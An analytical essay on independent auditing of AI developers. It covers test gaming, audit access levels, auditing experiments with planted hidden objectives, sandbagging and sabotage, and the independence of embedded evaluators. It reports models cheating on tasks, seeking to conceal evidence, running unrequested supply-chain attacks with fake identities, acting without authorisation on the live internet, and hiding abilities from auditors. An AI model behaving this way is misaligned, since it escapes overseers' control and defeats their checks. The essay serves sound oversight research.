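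METR also took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this cheating, it would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as pretending to share its developer's aims. This inference seems weak for subtler faults, as it would with planted defects, because a model that hid its behaviour well would not appear in the list of incidents. METR partly concedes this, saying it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

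### Telling deliberate gaming from ordinary optimisation

All developers try to improve their scores, mostly by legitimate means. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests will do better on a test of refusals. A company that trains on the whole public internet may accidentally include the test in its training data. A false pass harms the customer equally whether or not it was intended, but the principal needs to know if it was intended before punishing anyone or choosing a remedy. A contaminated test needs replacing, but a producer who cheated on it will probably look for a way to cheat on the replacement too.

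The gap between a system's scores on old and new questions shows how much the old score is inflated, but not whether the developer intended it, because accidental contamination and deliberate practice produce the same gap. In Gujarat, the bunching of pollution readings just below the legal limit was similarly ambiguous until back-checks ruled out the innocent explanations.

Evidence about design is more telling. Volkswagen's software responded to conditions that mattered only because they were part of the official test. In 2014, engineers added a feature that used the steering wheel's angle to recognise the test more reliably, and the company told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars. An AI developer's training data could provide similar evidence. One would expect it to include a broad collection of dangerous requests, but hundreds of rewordings of one inspector's questions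 would be hard to explain.

Internal records can show what people knew. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes engineers who realised they could not build a diesel that both met American emissions limits and attracted enough buyers, and chose to cheat. Staff later destroyed documents, and a court convicted the company of obstruction of justice as well as conspiracy. Few inspectors will see such records, and American investigators needed criminal powers to build their case.

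Outsiders can more easily observe how a producer behaves after somebody finds the problem. OpenAI published the faults in a test it had helped create, even though its own models scored well on it, and stopped reporting the results. It may also have had commercial reasons, since a test on which all the leading models score about the same is of little use for advertising. Volkswagen gave regulators misleading data and continued to sell the cars. Meta's use of 27 private versions falls somewhere in between. Arena says its rules allowed any developer to test private versions, so Meta was not necessarily breaking them, but readers of the ranking could not tell how many attempts were behind a score.

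Intent is harder to define for an AI system, but an inspector can still tell cheating from misunderstanding. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the cheating it counted may have come from unclear rules. An inspector could rerun the tasks with an explicit ban on the shortcut. If the cheating stops, the original instructions were probably unclear. If it continues, and especially if the model tries to hide it, the model has failed a test of whether it follows instructions, whatever its score on the task.

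## Which AI safety claims an outside tester can check

Most AI safety claims are about one of four things: what a system can do, whether its safeguards withstand misuse, whether it follows instructions and tells the truth, or whether the developer keeps to its stated practices. An inspector needs different evidence and access to check each one.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access the inspector needs | What a false pass looks like |
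|---|---|---|---|
| The system lacks a dangerous ability | Skilled testers try hard to bring the ability out and fail | The model without its safeguards, good tools, a large computing budget and preferably permission to train it | The model has the ability, but the test was too weak to reveal it |
| Its safeguards withstand misuse | Skilled attackers fail to get past them | The product exactly as users will get it, and details of how the safeguards work | An attacker succeeds with a method the testers did not try |
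| It does not deceive or act against instructions | It behaves well in many realistic situations that give it a reason to misbehave | Full transcripts, the model's written reasoning and records of real use | The model recognises the test, or the test leaves out the situations in which it misbehaves |
| The developer follows its stated practices | Records and staff accounts match the policy | Internal documents, logs and interviews | The paperwork is in order, but staff work differently or the company has a system that nobody disclosed |

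### Dangerous abilities

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test result that would refute a claim that two OpenAI models lack advanced hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The models had no login credentials, and AISI had not planted a way in. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

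Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the zero-failure rule, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent.

That figure applies only under the conditions of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model could do once inside a network than of whether it could get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading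 the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better in a more thorough test, since AISI said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve results. In an earlier study, listed on its blog, AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared to be. A certificate that a model lacks some ability should therefore state how much computing and expert time the inspector used in trying to bring it out. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so inspectors can often afford to try for longer.

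### Safeguards against misuse

Testers want the safeguards switched off when they measure a model's ability, but they need the product as customers will use it, with every filter in place, when they test the safeguards. The result of one test is a poor guide to the result of the other, because a very capable model may have strong safeguards and a weak one may have none.

In July 2025 CAISI, as the American government's testing institute was then called, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two security flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites.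 If the testers had stopped after their first analysis, they might have passed the product. Early access had helped them understand how the product was built.

Attackers also invent new methods after a test is over. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had passed every earlier test could have failed the next day without any change to the product. Because nobody can test a claim that no jailbreak exists, a developer could instead state how much effort an attack should take, which an inspector can test. For example, it could claim that a skilled team needs more than 100 hours to find a jailbreak.

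If the developer lets anyone download the model, an attacker can also retrain it. In October 2026 AISI reported on downloadable biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training, so a fair test of such a safeguard has to include attempts to undo it by retraining the model.

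### Behaviour

In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. Such attacks insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

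AISI ran the test in a simulation before Astra's public release, with the model's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra then created fake identities, used them to win the trust of the software's maintainers, and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

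Unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2 per cent, but they cannot explain all of it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But in some of those cases, Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

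To estimate how often the released product would do this, we would have to multiply three numbers:

harm rate = share of tasks that create such a situation × share of those in which the model attacks × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

Suppose that one task in 10,000 creates such a situation, that the model attacks in 29.2 per cent of those situations, and that the safeguards miss 5 per cent of attacks. The product would then complete about 1.5 attacks per million tasks, or 15 a day for a service that handles ten million tasks daily. AISI measured only the 29.2 per cent figure. The other two are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the result by the same factor. The measured figure is also uncertain, because AISI thought the model might have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

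The test refutes a claim that, with its filters off, Astra never attacks systems outside its instructions. It does not show how often customers would see such an attack, or whether the filters would stop it.

OpenAI's safety overview of Astra, by contrast, said that in its own tests the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes one of OpenAI's results, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because they tested the models in different situations. Astra may stay within the limits of most tasks but behave worse than Sol in the few that resemble AISI's simulation.

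The choice of situations therefore matters at least as much as the number of runs. AISI said that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model, but that finding failures no previous model had shown remained an open problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

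### The developer's own practices

Some claims about practices are clearly true or false. If a company says it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, an inspector can look for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and repeat some of the tests. However, the company produces the records and usually chooses which ones to hand over.

An outside reviewer may receive non-public evidence from a company, as METR did when it reviewed a claim by Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried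 to mark where its conclusions depended on the non-public evidence.

An outsider cannot check a claim this broad just by testing the model. Anthropic based its argument partly on its own audits of earlier models, so a reviewer also had to judge whether those audits would have revealed a problem.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust.

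| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees and does | Reliance on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; reads a limited set of documents; interviews key staff | Heavy: the auditor takes most company statements at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Removes and examines all safeguards; repeats a sample of the company's tests; reads records of decisions and incidents; interviews staff from several departments | Partial: the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that its samples are representative and the company is not deceiving it |
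| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examines the inner workings of every model; may investigate any system or decision; follows training and releases as they happen | Slight: the auditor assumes mainly that its monitoring works |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams check hardware, use tamper-evident logs and make surprise inspections | Almost none: the auditor expects the company to try to cheat |

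An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between a company's policy and its documents, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. SecureBio's four days with Astra were shorter than the few weeks usual even at this level. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries would not call such a brief engagement an audit, but they think it still provides better evidence than a company's own assessment.

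At AAL-2, an auditor can discover that a company published only its most favourable test results or that staff ignore a written procedure, but could still miss a secret training run or a problem in a system the auditor did not sample. At AAL-3, an auditor should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. An AAL-4 audit, which borrows from arms control, should detect even small hidden runs, so that rival countries could rely on it to verify an agreement.

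The levels describe an auditor's access and effort, which do not guarantee a correct verdict. An AAL-2 auditor who spends six months on the wrong questions may learn less than a skilled tester does in three weeks.

### Whether the higher levels are practical

Brundage and colleagues themselves raise the main objections to their scheme, including its cost. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. The AAL-1 estimate covers a single system, so a company that releases six systems a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million to audit them separately, and might get better value from one continuous audit. They suggest that automation could reduce costs, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise.

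Feasibility is a bigger obstacle. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of the time, but thought they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments began soon. AAL-4 needs ways to prove what a computer chip has been doing even if its owner is trying to hide it. When the stakes are very high, a very sceptical reader would not rely on anything less than AAL-4, so no audit could currently satisfy that reader in such cases.

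Developers also have reason to worry that an auditor with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could leak or lose them. But according to the proposal, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict rules. An auditor could work on the company's premises, or run its tests in a sealed computing environment that also hides the questions from the developer. AISI and Anthropic have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

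Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They understand testing better than most people, but their employers could gain from a rule that required more of it.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers have tried to measure auditors' detection rates by training specific flaws into models and asking auditors who have not been told about the flaws to investigate the models.

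In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in the way it was graded and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. In a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI system did the auditing. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. It succeeded largely because it had tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, which an ordinary customer does not have.

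In Marks and colleagues' game, the auditors knew that there was something to find. A real auditor has to find bad models without condemning good ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both skills in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged (hid an ability during testing) on certain tasks. The team gave the harmless models odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings, but could not train the models.

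The auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two that were hiding their abilities, and they cleared the other. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training a model on a single correct answer to a task restored its full performance on that task, which exposed a sandbagger they had missed. The other sandbagger underperformed on only one kind of task, and the auditors ran out of time to try the training on that kind. The same training improved some harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

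An inspector does not have to prove that a model was sandbagging to check a claim about its dangerous abilities, such as whether it can plan an attack. If the developer allows it, the inspector can train the model on an example and test it again. The method may fail if nobody can write a good example, as with open-ended research, or if the model learns to perform well only during training.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* reported a much better result for Anthropic's own audit. The company trained three models to sabotage its work, without training them to avoid detection, and added two harmless ones. A researcher with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. The assistant alone exposed only one saboteur. It flagged damning evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that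 evidence was lost when it averaged scores across about 2,100 conversations.

Catching all three saboteur models is encouraging, but the sample is very small. An auditor who catches only 37 per cent of such models would still catch three in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs also did little to hide, and the investigator does similar work in the company's real audits, so the result may not apply to outsiders with less experience of its models.

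In the largest of these studies, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the study did not measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

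The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but slightly reduced success on the harder ones, often because the auditor followed false leads from them. More access therefore did not always improve this automated auditor's findings, though a human expert might use the same tools better.

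Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, since training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave recognisable traces, while a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training could be more diffuse. But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, while a model that developed the same strategy by itself might have to work it out in writing, where an auditor could read it. Success rates from these experiments are therefore most useful for comparing auditors and methods, and are a poor guide to the share of real flaws that an audit would catch.

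### Changes after the test

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to filters, tools and instructions that make an audit out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer makes one such change a week, and each has a 2 per cent chance of seriously weakening a safeguard. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 65 per cent.

An inspector can first check that customers get the version it tested. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the tested model's answers, which identify it like a fingerprint, with those in the public product's answers. To account for later changes, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Under their proposal, auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, its models at every major release, and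 its filters and settings continuously. Continuous review requires permanent access, so an inspector who leaves after three weeks cannot do it.

### Systems used only inside the company

A developer usually has many more models than it sells, including unfinished versions, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the developer's best-known product may therefore leave its riskiest system unexamined.

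Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. A model that sabotaged this work could make the next model less safe without harming customers. Treutlein and colleagues' sabotaging models did most of their damage on Anthropic's own tasks and behaved almost normally on most others. An outsider who tested them with typical customer requests would probably have passed them.

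An inspector needs examples of the company's internal work to find such a fault. These examples also make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. On their measure of how hard tests are to tell from real use, the auditor's score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

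Testing can put an unreleased system in contact with the outside world. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. AISI said the attempts failed and that it knew of no harm. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. A certificate for the commercial versions would therefore not have covered the configurations tested.

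An inspector also cannot ask to test a model that it has never heard of. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips, so that a large training run missing from the records shows up as unexplained use. This is technically difficult, and at AAL-1 and AAL-2 the auditor would probably have to accept the company's own account of its chip use.

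## Who chooses, pays and edits AI evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access the same day.

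Neither promise settled the details that an evaluator's independence depends on: who selects and pays it, who sets its scope, controls its access and approves what it publishes, and what other business or career ties it has with the company. By mid-November Anthropic had announced arrangements with three evaluators and OpenAI with four. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI's evaluators have published some of their terms.

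| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's, for a team of six | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Simulated attacks, model behaviour, safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | What Anthropic agrees to give | Anthropic must approve |
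| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting their developers | Selected models, records and staff, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

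### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible reasons to reject someone, but an evaluator that needs the client's approval for its staff may hesitate to propose a known critic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. However, as the French technology site Clubic pointed out, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of Faculty's work. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay, which would resemble the central pool in Gujarat.

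METR takes no payment for its work with AI companies, including the Hugging Face review, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Transluce is not accepting a fee from OpenAI either, though OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

Money is probably not METR's main constraint. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. For comparison, Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four assurance levels, founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of AI companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would support about 150 people for a year, although METR has many other projects.

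The companies can still spend far more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still have something to lose by upsetting the companies it evaluates. NPR reported that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing.

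### Business and personal ties

Since December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. If Faculty wrote a harsh report, Accenture could put more at risk than the evaluation fee. The relevant profit in the repeat-business condition for collusion is therefore what Accenture earns from the whole relationship.

In September a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. They argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Accenture answered NPR's questions by pointing to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the possible conflict. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told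 Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

A large consulting firm also has a reputation to protect, but that discourages lenient reports only if outsiders can detect them. In October, Faculty's access and reporting arrangements were still under discussion.

METR has personal ties to AI companies, though no such joint business. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who say METR is not really independent of Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, which bar them from auditing people they have lived with or dated.

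METR disclosed these ties itself and has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the risk of bias with the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in safety assurance, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have had some contact with the companies. The problem is likely to persist because, as Kahn notes, AI companies make lucrative offers to the few people who could audit them.

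OpenAI, a client of Goodfire, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI remains a possible buyer. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

### What the evaluators may examine

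METR's six staff at Anthropic have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it.

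In September, Accenture was to have employee-like access too. By October, Anthropic had divided its evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the top one. Newer partners start lower while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This precaution is reasonable, but it also lets Anthropic decide when an evaluator can publish freely.

OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. METR can set its own priorities for studying misaligned behaviour, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI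 follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge.

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

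OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said that they had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims under review. This may well be true of Apollo's four claims. But if OpenAI chooses both the claims and the employees to be interviewed, an accurate report on those claims could still leave out the company's most serious problem.

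OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers made the limits on conversation more controversial. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators, and OpenAI disputes the link. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised much more. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything their managers have not approved.

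Time and staff limit what evaluators can do with their access. For the Hugging Face review, OpenAI first gave three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

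### Who can edit the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

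Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose major redactions.

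The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that can redact anything confidential has a good deal of control if most of the evidence is confidential. The companies also discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would help protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

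In November, METR reported on its 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had used its right to redact most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

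Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and increase the danger. This is a better reason for redacting than avoiding embarrassment, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement because they cannot repeat its reasoning from the evidence. McCandlish also said that this project was separate from the embedded scheme and had begun well before it, so its redactions may not be typical of later ones.

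An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but Apollo may be unable to confirm a true account without documents that OpenAI controls.

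Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The public report could therefore omit the most important finding. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But the committee belongs to the same organisation as the company under review, so the public will have to trust it to act.

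These terms are still better than those of a few years ago. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement about METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude, calls those projects informal pilots or research collaborations. It says nobody should consider them audits, partly because they took place under non-disclosure agreements.

### Influence and proof of collusion

None of these disputes has produced proof that an evaluator changed a verdict to please a developer. The critics mainly object to who controls the evaluators' access, staff and publications, and that control could make such a change easier.

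METR and Redwood Research came closest to describing an effect of these pressures. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This shows that a company can influence a report without asking for anything, because evaluators hope to be invited back. It does not amount to collusion, because METR and Redwood stood by their findings and told readers about the pressure.

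Some of METR's published findings are evidence that it does not habitually try to please Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

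Other reports are less informative about METR's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had little chance of finding a problem that the company had missed. The November finding that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before is not clearly bad news for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

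In Gujarat, researchers discovered the scale of false reporting only by repeating the auditors' measurements. Nobody has done the same for AI evaluators, so the absence of proof that they report falsely is less reassuring. OpenAI's scheme provides little opportunity for such checks because its four assessors will mostly examine different things. Two evaluators could instead study the same model separately and publish both sets of results. This would cost more and require the company to trust a second team with its secrets, but a consistent difference between the results would be hard to attribute to chance.

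### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank understands its risks better than any outsider, so the regulator sends people in to spot dangerous behaviour early.

METR's evaluators at Anthropic are comparable to bank examiners in their access to information. Both can follow decisions as people make them, talk to staff and read internal records, which visitors who come for a few days cannot do properly. But Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank does not choose its regulator, agree the examiner's scope or decide whether the examiner may return next year. A bank regulator can also order changes. METR's main power is to publish, which bank examiners usually cannot do because their findings are confidential. An evaluator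 without legal powers therefore depends more on the right to publish than a bank examiner does, and redactions weaken it more.

Bank supervision also operates on a different scale. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's team could set priorities instead of reading everything, and six specialists might still find more than a large team of generalists. But they will leave most of the material unexamined.

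Even with legal authority, examiners may not act on what they see. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The government can also restrain its examiners. Hill (2026), in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to drop recent policies that made it harder to criticise banks formally. The banking precedent supports placing inspectors inside AI companies, but it also suggests that access achieves little unless somebody has the power and the will to use the findings.

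### Releases that testing stopped

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Amodei apparently does not think this is enough for the most dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June he called for mandatory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw models.

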